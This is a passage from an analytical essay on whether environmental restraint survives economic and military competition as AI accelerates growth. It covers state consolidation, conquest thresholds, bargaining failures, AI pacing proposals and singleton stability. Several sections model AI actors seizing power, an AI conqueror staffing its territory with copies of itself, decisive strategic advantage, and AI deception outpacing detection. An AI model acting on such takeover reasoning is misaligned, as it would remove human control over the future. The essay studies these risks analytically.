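I would not put much weight on this, because the relationship has not held recently. The economy doubled nearly four times in the past 75 years, while the colonial empires and the Soviet Union broke up. The effective number by area was lowest in 1925, at 9.

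### Why Europe thinned out, and why empires break up

Europe had over 1,000 independent polities around AD 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century, according to the sociologist Charles Tilly, as summarised in *A Millennium of European State Formation* (Stuurman 1995). Tilly counted about 200 in 1500 and 25 in 1918. He attributed the decline to the rising cost of war, which led states that could raise money and soldiers on a large scale to absorb those that could not.

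Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched European borders with records of wars from 1490 to 1790 and found that war contributed strongly to the growth of the great powers. Conquest can also pay for more conquest. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from occupied German territory that it barely had to raise taxes at home. Captured robot factories might strengthen an attacker much faster, because they could start building copies of themselves for the new owner.

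If nothing had interrupted this feedback, Europe would have ended up as one empire. It came close under Napoleon and Hitler, and China did unify. In Europe, the threatened states usually rearmed, copied the attacker's methods or formed alliances. AI actors could do all three if they noticed the threat in time. Copying would be easiest where technology spreads quickly, which is also where one actor is least likely to outgrow the rest.

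Scott Abramson disagrees with Tilly in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016). Between 1100 and 1790 small European states were more likely to survive than large ones, and the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres to about 300. The average size more than doubled between 1400 and 1790 because of a few giants. Abramson argues that small states survived because rich cities could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. The two studies can be reconciled, since the giants could grow through war while hundreds of small states survived beside them. Most of the small states disappeared after the French Revolution, when states began to conscript whole populations.

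An AI economy may resemble the earlier period in that military strength would depend on wealth and industry instead of population, if actors can buy or build robot soldiers. A small, rich group could then defend itself for a long time, but it would lose this advantage if its restraint made it poorer than its neighbours.

The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now. Some newcomers, such as Switzerland, which joined in 2002, already existed, but many were former colonies. The rise partly reverses an earlier fall. *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, reports that the number of states declined from 1816–20 onwards, and that many of those that disappeared, including Korea and Cambodia, later came back. *Accelerating Global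 State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a longer pattern in which each leading power was larger relative to the world than the one before. That pattern now seems to have stalled, because no single state is large enough to replace the United States.

Empires also tend not to last. Taagepera found that large polities stayed above half their peak size for a median of 130 years, and that this had not changed in 5,000 years. One reason, according to Carneiro, is that chiefs who conquered their neighbours often left the defeated chiefs in office, and those chiefs broke away at the first opportunity. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, instead replaced defeated chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons.

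An AI conqueror could go much further by putting copies of itself in charge of everything it took. Bostrom thought that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might keep a singleton stable forever. Even an ordinary empire might last long enough to matter. An economy that doubled every year would use up the 13 doublings available on Earth in 13 years, and an empire that lasted 130 years would last ten times as long as that.

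### When a lead becomes conquest

An actor with a larger economy can conquer one with a smaller economy only if weapons and geography allow it. Suppose an attacker needs r times the defender's output to win. If attacking is easy, r might be 1.5. Soldiers have an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, at least locally. The next table starts a restrained and an unrestrained actor at equal size, with a restraint cost (c) of 10%, and counts the unrestrained actor's doublings until it can conquer the other. The last column assumes no trade and uses Davidson's equation, in which an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

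| Output the attacker needs, relative to the defender | Restrained actor's share then | Doublings, steady growth | Doublings, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40% | 6 | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 25% | 16 | 4.4 |
| 20 times | 5% | 43 | 7.6 |

The unrestrained actor's waste heat reaches the 1% line after about seven doublings. Under steady growth, the unrestrained actor can conquer its rival before then only if attacking is easy. Under accelerating growth, it can do so even if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. Such a conquest removes the restrained actor far sooner than selection would and leaves the unrestrained one in control.

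A restrained actor could also win. If it starts with 60% of joint output, it already has 1.5 times its rival's output and could attack at once. After winning, it could limit pollution without falling behind a competitor. But the war itself might do a lot of damage, and Carneiro pointed out that overwhelming a country is much easier than pacifying it, as the United States found in Iraq.

Nuclear weapons can let a small economy deter conquest by a much larger one. Assadi gives the example of North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. It has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul with artillery. An attacker with twenty times the output could still lose more than it gained. A nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have real leverage over one with the other 95%.

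But deterrence could fail suddenly. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and nobody else could, it might be able to conquer the world without an economic lead. If everyone learned to block them, the advantage would return to whoever had the strongest conventional forces. AI could contribute to either outcome, for example by finding submarines or designing better interceptors.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead large enough to take over the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI gains one depends on how long the AI takes to improve compared with how far behind its competitors are, which is much the same comparison as in Millidge's condition for pulling away.

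An actor with the advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. Bostrom attributes this kind of hesitation to factors such as uncertainty, internal disagreement, the drawbacks of a takeover and goals that a modest amount of power can satisfy. An AI might have none of these reasons to hesitate. The American lead also lasted only four years, less than a fifth of the time an economy growing at 3% takes to double. In an economy that doubled every year, an actor with a four-year lead would be 16 times as large as an otherwise equal rival, so attacking would be less risky.

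### A defence nobody can break

If defence is strong enough, competition can end while many actors remain. A group that can hold its land, supply its machines and ignore foreign prices can spend as much as it likes on things that do not help it grow. Its share of the world economy shrinks, but it keeps its territory. Assadi's model therefore includes defence as a third way out of competition, alongside world government and coordination.

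Assadi notes that groups could reach this position by strategy-stealing, competing hard until defence becomes dominant, but they might have to give up consumption now for a very distant benefit.

Strong defence also protects groups that are careless with the environment, so nobody can force them to stop polluting. If even 1% of the economy kept growing behind an unbreakable defence, it could eventually do the environmental damage by itself, and the majority could only offer it money, refuse to trade with it or put up sunshades. If attack were easier, the majority could shut down the polluting factories.

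So the careful side would want weapons to favour defence while it is smaller and offence while it is larger. But nobody can change this balance at will, because the physics of weapons is much the same for everyone.

### Wendt's argument that a world state will come

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that competition between states must eventually end in a world state, meaning a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that this would take one or two centuries.

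Wendt argued that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and fight when others refuse. He also argued that states without a common government keep making weapons more destructive, so refusing recognition becomes more dangerous. Any arrangement short of a world state would leave some of this conflict in place and so be unstable. He expected the world to pass from a bare system of states to a society of states with shared rules, then to a world society that protects individuals, then to collective security, in which all states defend each one, and finally to a world state. Setbacks could delay this process, but it would keep resuming until it reached a world state.

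Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for choice, although Wendt's school of thought had stressed that states make the system they live in. Leaders who foresee a world state and dislike it can work against it. I think weapons are a bigger problem for Wendt's argument. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive ever built, and for 80 years they have helped states stay separate. If deterrence is stable enough, more destructive weapons might preserve many states indefinitely.

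AI also weakens the other half of the argument, because a demand for recognition pushes towards a world state only if the actors feel it. AI systems that run industrial groups might not care whether anyone respects them. They could have other reasons to unite, such as freeing the resources they use to guard against each other, but those are closer to Dai's reasons for a merger than to Wendt's reasons for a world state.

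Even if Wendt is right, a world government that took a century to form could come too late to limit waste heat. At 3% growth, the economy would double only about four times in that century, which would leave enough time, but it would double a hundred times if it doubled every year.

Governments might unite faster after a shock. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew directly out of world wars, and suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton. Warming from waste heat would be a poor trigger because the oceans delay most of it, so the shock could come after industry had grown far past the line. A new ideology might also unite countries. Assadi asks what someone in AD 600 would have predicted for the Middle East. They would probably have compared the chances of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

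### Fearon's two obstacles

Actors can also limit pollution by agreement, without a common government. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s licensed a fixed number of boats and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because a boat in the wrong spot got in another fisher's way.

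Powerful actors often fail to agree even when a deal would help them all. James Fearon explained why in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two groups dispute control of an economy worth 100. The first would win a war with 60% probability, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The first group can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the second 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the first group between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting, so if they fight, something must have kept them from reaching such a deal.

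One reason is private information. If the second group wrongly thinks its rival has only a 35% chance of winning, it expects 65 − 10 = 55 from war and will offer at most 45. The first group won't accept less than 50, so they fight. The groups can't easily solve this by telling each other the truth, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving its strength may reveal information that weakens it. For example, evidence that US nuclear forces could survive a first strike would probably also make them easier to destroy.

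The other reason is that neither side can bind itself to an agreement. A group that receives 60% of the disputed resources becomes stronger and can then demand the rest.

Restraint makes this commitment problem worse. Suppose a careful and a careless group each hold half of the economy and have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10% of the total. The careful group can expect 40% from fighting now. If c is 10%, its share falls below 40% after about six doublings of peace. A careful group that looks further ahead than that and cares about its share may do better by attacking early, unless its rival can promise to share later gains. Six doublings take 140 years at 3% growth, which is too far off to worry most governments, but only six months in an economy that doubles every month.

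AI might reduce both obstacles. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A state might use them to prove its strength without revealing where its weapons are. AI negotiators might also be easier to inspect than human leaders, who cannot easily prove their resolve without a reliable lie detector. To make promises binding, rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. They could also put deposits in escrow that a cheat would lose, as Jon Hovi and co-authors proposed for environmental treaties.

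A deposit has to keep up with growth. Money worth 10% of a group's output today would be worth less than 0.1% of its output once that output had doubled seven times, and the group could then cheat and hardly notice losing the deposit. A deposit of shares in the group's own factories would hold its value better.

Each of these methods could also fail, or help a cheat. AI may get better at deception faster than at detecting it. Because neural networks are so hard to interpret, Assadi is unconvinced by predictions that advanced AIs will coordinate almost perfectly by sharing their code. Treaty bots need software that both sides trust. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked programmers to write honest-looking code that would sabotage an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winning program changed how many bytes the detector analysed, so that an object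 with a very small amount of nuclear material would pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to earn credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads.

Cheating on a waste heat treaty would be harder than cheating on limits for pollutants that are easy to conceal. Satellites already measure the heat that Earth gives off, and a thousand terawatts of industry would be impossible to hide. The main obstacle is commitment, because everyone could see the treaty failing and still have no way to stop it.

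Agreement would be easier if the actors wanted less from each other. Most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so wealthy societies have less to gain from robbing their neighbours. Assadi warns that this is a fact about present human psychology. An AI that wants as many factories as possible may value the trillionth as much as the first, in which case growth would not make it more willing to compromise.

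### Political years and economic doublings

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's report, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, says that experts now have two years to write a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

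| Process | Years | Doublings at 3% growth | Doublings at one a year | Doublings at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the weapons rules | 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 24 |
| The path the United States proposed | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 60 |
| The talks so far | 13 | 0.6 | 13 | 156 |
| Wendt's shorter guess for a world state | 100 | 4 | 100 | 1,200 |

If environmental talks began when industry started to double every year, and went as slowly as these, the parties would agree to write rules after 13 years, just as energy use matched all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the economy doubled every month, energy use would reach that level in 13 months.

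Governments can agree faster than this. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, in September 1987. An economy that doubled every year would double a little over twice in those 28 months. But the ozone talks had begun years earlier, only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were already in development.

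AI could shorten the negotiations. Agents could draft and compare thousands of texts in a day and work out how each clause would affect every party. The time saved would be limited by the steps agents cannot do. If elections, votes in parliament, visits by inspectors and meetings where leaders decide whether to trust each other made up a tenth of a 13-year negotiation, it would still take at least 1.3 years. In that time, an economy that doubles every year would double about once, and one that doubles every month would double about 16 times. If AI systems held power themselves, they could skip most of the human steps, but people would then have little say in how much pollution the treaty allowed.

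Much of the delay in Geneva came from governments that did not want binding rules, and quicker drafting will not change their minds. Faster growth might even discourage them from signing, since a government that expects to lead in a year would do better to wait and negotiate from a stronger position. But governments that expect to fall behind have good reason to seek an early agreement, as do restrained actors, whose bargaining power falls with every doubling.

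### The pacing proposals of 2026

Governments and companies could slow down the technology instead of speeding up politics, which would leave more years for politics per doubling. Several proposals in late 2026 would do this for AI. They could delay when AI can run an industrial economy, or create an authority able to limit its growth, though none limits pollution.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* also reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.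 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came up with the suggestion.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. A treaty limiting chimney smoke would have a similar weakness if factories could release the same waste into rivers.

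Anthropic had also acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

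The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that one company's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. The effect is presumably so small because the company's other research continues and its competitors keep training. If the same ratio held for longer pauses, one company would have to stop training for about 20 years to postpone dangerous capabilities by one year, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from agreements that cover everyone.

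Legislation could cover every company in one country. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
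- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limit, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time the economy would complete a small fraction of a doubling at present growth, but 18 doublings if it doubled every month, so the act would have to become law well before growth sped up.

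President Trump is an obstacle to both legislation and a treaty. In early November he said that some guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The condition about China is another case of Fearon's commitment problem, because a government that slows down first has no guarantee that its rival will follow.

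Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the economy keeps growing at about 3% a year, it will complete less than a tenth of a doubling before the next president takes office. If robot factories start doubling every year before then, the next president would have fewer careful actors left to bring into a treaty, or the careless ones would already be too strong to need one.

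## The argument that consolidation comes first, premise by premise

Slow treaties matter less if the contest between careful and careless actors ends early for some other reason. An optimist could argue in four steps that it will:

1. A small restraint cost needs many doublings to change the mix of actors much.
2. Consolidation needs only a few doublings.
3. Whoever ends up in charge will therefore be about as restrained as the average actor was at the start.
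4. With no rivals left to overtake it, the winner can stay restrained for as long as it likes.

If all four premises are right, consolidation happens before selection can remove restraint. Suppose restrained actors start with half the economy, restraint lowers their growth rate by 1%, and everything consolidates after three doublings. They would still hold 49.5% of the economy at that point. The argument gets weaker if restraint slows growth more or consolidation takes longer. The premises also depend on each other, because whatever makes consolidation fast may make restraint disappear fast too.

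### Growth that rewards size

Chemists have studied a similar contest between molecules that copy themselves from a shared supply of raw material. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, applied the results to bank interest. They use the equation

growth per year = i × x^p

where x is the size of a population or a fortune, i is its efficiency, and p sets how strongly growth depends on size. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and large and small competitors grow at the same percentage rate. When p is 2, a competitor twice as large grows twice as fast, as in Davidson's equation. Restraint lowers i, so with c at 10% a restrained actor has an i of 0.9 if its rival has 1.

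| p | What determines the final outcome | Restrained actors with c at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both survive, and the ratio of their sizes is the square of the ratio of their efficiencies | Settle at 45% of the total |
| 1 | The more efficient one takes everything, whatever its starting size | Disappear slowly |
| 2 | The one with the larger product of efficiency and starting size takes everything | Win if they start more than 1.11 times as large, and otherwise disappear quickly |

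A p of 1/2 might describe actors that each mine their own territory and have to dig poorer ore as they grow. Restraint would then last indefinitely without consolidation, but it would not protect the air, because careless actors would still run 55% of a growing industry.

*Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) extends the bottom row to any p above 1 and any number of competitors, and calls the result "survival of the first". Once one type dominates, a more efficient newcomer cannot invade. If restrained groups held 99% of an economy with p at 2, a careless newcomer with the other 1% would keep losing share unless restraint cut the others' growth by about 99%. Accelerating growth could therefore protect a majority, whether careful or careless, from start-ups of the other kind, provided the start-ups could not trade or copy.

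This is a problem for the first two premises. Under steady growth, a small restraint cost takes a very long time to matter, but no actor outgrows the others. Under accelerating growth without trade, one actor can take over within about ten doublings, but a restrained actor that started level with its rival disappears almost as fast, even if c is only 1%. Outgrowing is itself a form of selection, so an economy can't have fast outgrowing and slow selection at the same time.

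The two premises are consistent only if consolidation comes from something other than growth, such as a merger or a conquest in the first few doublings. If one AI could defeat the others within days, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think possible, whether restraint survived would depend on which AI won.

### The odds that the winner is restrained

To expect the winner to be about as restrained as the average actor was at the start, we need some reason to think that each actor's chance of winning is proportional to its starting size. This is exactly true in the yard-sale model, where at each step two random traders toss a fair coin for some fraction of the poorer one's wealth. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one trader almost surely ends up with everything. Because the coin is fair, a trader that starts with 5% of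 the wealth must still have 5% on average at the end. Since it ends with all or nothing, it has a 5% chance of getting everything.

*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains why fair bets produce a single owner. The stake is always a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, so the richer one can survive a longer run of losses. The poorer one's stakes also shrink as it loses, which makes recovery harder. If it loses 20% of its wealth and then wins 20% of what remains, it has only 96% of what it started with.

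The proof uses the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Each bet raises the expected index by at least twice the square of the stake. If two of the ten equal industrial groups bet 2% of all wealth, the index rises by an average of 8 points from 1,000. The index can never exceed 10,000, so the stakes must eventually shrink to zero, which happens only when all traders but one are broke.

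Börgers and Greengard note that in this model a trader that always bets less than the others is neither more nor less likely to end up with everything. Environmental restraint differs from this kind of caution because a group that pays for clean-up does so however the coin lands, so it loses a little on average. A tax can prevent complete consolidation. If everyone pays 1% of their wealth at each step and ten traders share the proceeds equally, each of them always has at least 0.1% of the total. The spread of techniques from leaders to followers might have a similar effect.

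Now suppose that careful and careless groups start with equal shares, growth is steady, and a contest like this settles who is in charge after eight doublings. With c at 10%, the odds that the winner is restrained are

2^(−0.1 × 8) = 0.57

which is about 36 to 64 instead of 50 to 50. The odds are worse if size brings more than a proportional advantage. A company twice as large might be four times as likely to win, for example because it can afford better weapons or buy rivals more cheaply.

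| Restraint cost (c) | Chance that the winner is restrained, if winning follows size | The same, if winning follows the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% |
| 5% | 43% | 36% |
| 10% | 36% | 25% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% |

So the winner is about as restrained as the starting mix if restraint costs 1%, and much less restrained if it costs 10%. Consolidation after eight doublings would also come a little late for the climate, because waste heat from the careless half would by then be about twice the 1% line. A careful winner could stop the growth, but it would still face the warming already caused.

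Under accelerating growth without trade, whoever has a large enough lead always wins, whereas in the lottery a larger share only raises the chance of winning. Chance still matters if nobody knows who will be ahead when growth takes off. Suppose the careful side's starting share could be anything between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. With c at 10% and p at 2, the careful side needs 52.6% to win, so its chance is about 37%, almost the same as in the lottery. If growth accelerates more gently, so that output must double three times before the growth rate doubles, it needs 57.8% and its chance falls to 11%, because restraint has more time to erode a small lead.

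### Who tries to win

The lottery also assumes that careful and careless actors are equally eager to take over, and they may not be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that very capable AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so those willing to abandon safety may build it first. It also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines whether a step is taken, because any of them can take it alone.

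Seizing power is such a step, and an actor that holds back, as the United States did with its early nuclear monopoly, is not among the winners. If careless actors were twice as likely as careful ones of the same size to attempt a takeover, the odds in the example would fall from 36:64 to about 22:78. Ten more doublings of selection with c at 10% would have the same effect. Even if consolidation came before selection had any effect, the winner would probably be less restrained than the average actor.

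One reply is that early leaders have the most slack. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this for AI safety in a paper that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each firm has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, a losing firm gets a fraction 1 − e of the benefit, where e measures the hostility between the firms.

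Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and everyone knows it. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ, so its prize would be worth at most s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

A leader ahead by 0.2, with a hostility of 0.5, can maintain a safety level of 0.4. With twice the lead, it can maintain 0.8.

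If safety in this model stands for environmental restraint, a leader with a big lead can keep a lot of restraint and still win. But the runner-up holds back only because a disaster would ruin the prize for it too. An AI system that needs no air would lose nothing by polluting, so it would drop all restraint and win whenever the leader's restraint exceeded the size of its lead. The leader could then keep restraint of only 0.2, instead of 0.4, without losing.

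In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's choices in earlier rounds, so one side's recklessness could spread to the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who showed that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who found that firms find it harder to keep a slow pace when they can hide their systems' capabilities. These findings suggest that a secure early leader would be more careful than the same firm in a close race.

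But slack only allows restraint, and the leader must still want it. How much it does may depend on how it won. A coup or conquest selects for ruthlessness, so the premise is too optimistic about a conqueror. A voluntary union might select the other way, since actors that give up power to solve shared problems probably care about those problems more than most. A world government that grew out of climate treaties could therefore be more restrained than its average member, and the premise would then be too pessimistic.

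### Competition inside the winner

A careful winner would still have to keep control of its own divisions. Bostrom thinks it could, because a singleton has no competitors that could overtake it while it taxes the careless ones. Suppose its careful and careless divisions are equally large, and restraint slows the careful ones' growth by a tenth. If it moves 5% of the careless divisions' investment to the careful ones, both kinds grow at 95% of full speed and stay equally large.

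A singleton would have a problem if it did nothing about selection among its own departments, which can be very fast. Suppose 99% of departments are careful, and every week headquarters distributes capital in proportion to what each department earned the week before. If nobody counts pollution and careful departments earn a tenth less, the ratio of careful to careless capital falls by a tenth every week. Careless departments would hold half of all capital after 44 weeks, whereas taking half of an open market from the same start would require 66 doublings.

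The owner can reverse this just as quickly. If headquarters charged careless departments a fifth of their earnings for pollution, the careful ones' share would rise from half back to 99% in 39 weeks.

However, the owner can correct only what it notices. Bostrom thinks advanced minds could copy themselves almost without error, but could still develop unexpected traits when they learn, grow or combine modules from different minds. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society that bans experiments and reorganisation, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. He therefore prefers separate tax codes for different kinds of agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous ones.

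Carlsmith is less sure that control of this kind is possible. Selection can act on departments, copies, habits and ideas at the same time, and it is unclear what stopping it at every level would mean. An agent that at first wants factories as a means to something else may also come to want them for their own sake, which may give it an edge over agents that still remember the original purpose. The winner's successors could drift in the same way.

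Keeping the air clean is easier than preserving a whole set of values, so the fourth premise is more plausible for one physical limit than for goodness in general. A singleton can let its divisions pursue any goals as long as their total waste heat, which is easy to measure, stays below a limit. The premise would still fail if the part that enforced the limit no longer valued it, or if the divisions grew powerful enough to ignore it.

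### When rivals return

A winner might also break up. Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then dissolved into competing states would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. If a world government faced a constant risk of breaking up and had a median life of 130 years, like the large polities Taagepera measured, it would have about a one-in-200 chance of lasting a thousand years. If it had held waste heat just below the damage threshold, its successors would cross that threshold before their waste heat doubled.

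A lack of competition may itself cause decline. Assadi mentions Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot as they age. A world government that rotted would have no competitor to replace it.

Space could bring back rivalry even if the government on Earth stayed strong. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent colonies are within reach. A ruler might keep control of colonies around the Sun, where messages take hours at most, but a signal to the nearest star takes more than four years. Asked whether a civilisation that limited competition at home would lose to aliens that had not, Carlsmith agreed that it would, but guessed that life is so rare that we may have no neighbours.

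Rivals in space would not heat Earth directly, but they could still do harm by building solar collectors closer to the Sun that block Earth's light. They would lose almost nothing by leaving that light alone, so they would need only a very slight preference for keeping humans alive to do so, but they would need at least that.

Preventing all this has its own dangers. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is a simpler rule for its rulers than working out which changes threaten them. It might also keep the air clean, so all four premises could be true in a world that was terrible to live in. Assadi suggests that agreements among many states may be a more promising goal than a world government.

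Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need strong limits on competition, at least against agents that want growth for its own sake, but warns that trying to impose those limits could lead to tyranny, incompetence or a monopoly that crushes anyone new. Bostrom is more hopeful, because a minimal singleton could allow experiments while keeping the power to step in later. Much depends on whether a singleton that rarely intervened would still be competent when it needed to.

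### Growth and diffusion together

The first two premises depend most on whether growth accelerates and whether techniques spread freely. How freely techniques spread depends partly on how many companies sell the best AI. Davidson, in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, expects that if several AI companies compete to advise German factories, the factories may keep most of the gains. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, and Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually buy up most of the world's physical capital. Consolidation among AI companies could therefore slow the spread of techniques and so speed up consolidation everywhere else.

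Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. A reader of the Forethought essay argued that leaks and spying will fall sharply once no humans hold the important knowledge, because there will be nobody to bribe and no place for a human spy. The reader thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless other nations attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

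If growth is steady but techniques don't spread, a leader can win by inventing faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts level with the others and its inventions let it grow twice as fast. Without restraint, it reaches 99% after doubling about 13 times. With c at 10%, it has to double about 15 times, because restraint slows its growth much less than its inventions speed it up. The leader has to keep inventing faster, though, because a constant lead in years would never grow into a takeover.

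The table below takes c as 10%. The first three rows start careful and careless actors at equal size.

| Conditions | Doublings until one side has 99% by growth alone | Which process finishes first | What happens to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, techniques spread freely | 66, far more than the 13 doublings of energy use available on Earth | Neither, unless a merger, conquest or treaty intervenes | The restrained share falls to 29% after 13 doublings, and waste heat passes the 1% line after about seven |
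| Steady growth, techniques don't spread | 13 to 15, if the leader grows twice as fast | Consolidation, if the leader's technical advantage is much larger than c | The leader's own policy prevails, so restraint survives if the leader is careful |
| Accelerating growth, techniques and trade flow freely | 66 | Neither, but the doublings may take only a few years, which leaves treaties little time | The same as under steady growth, but much sooner on the calendar |
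| Accelerating growth, no trade or copying | About 8 to 21, if the leader starts with 60% | Both at once, because outgrowing is selection | Restraint takes over if careful actors start with more than 53% to 63% of output, depending on how sharply growth accelerates, and otherwise nearly disappears |
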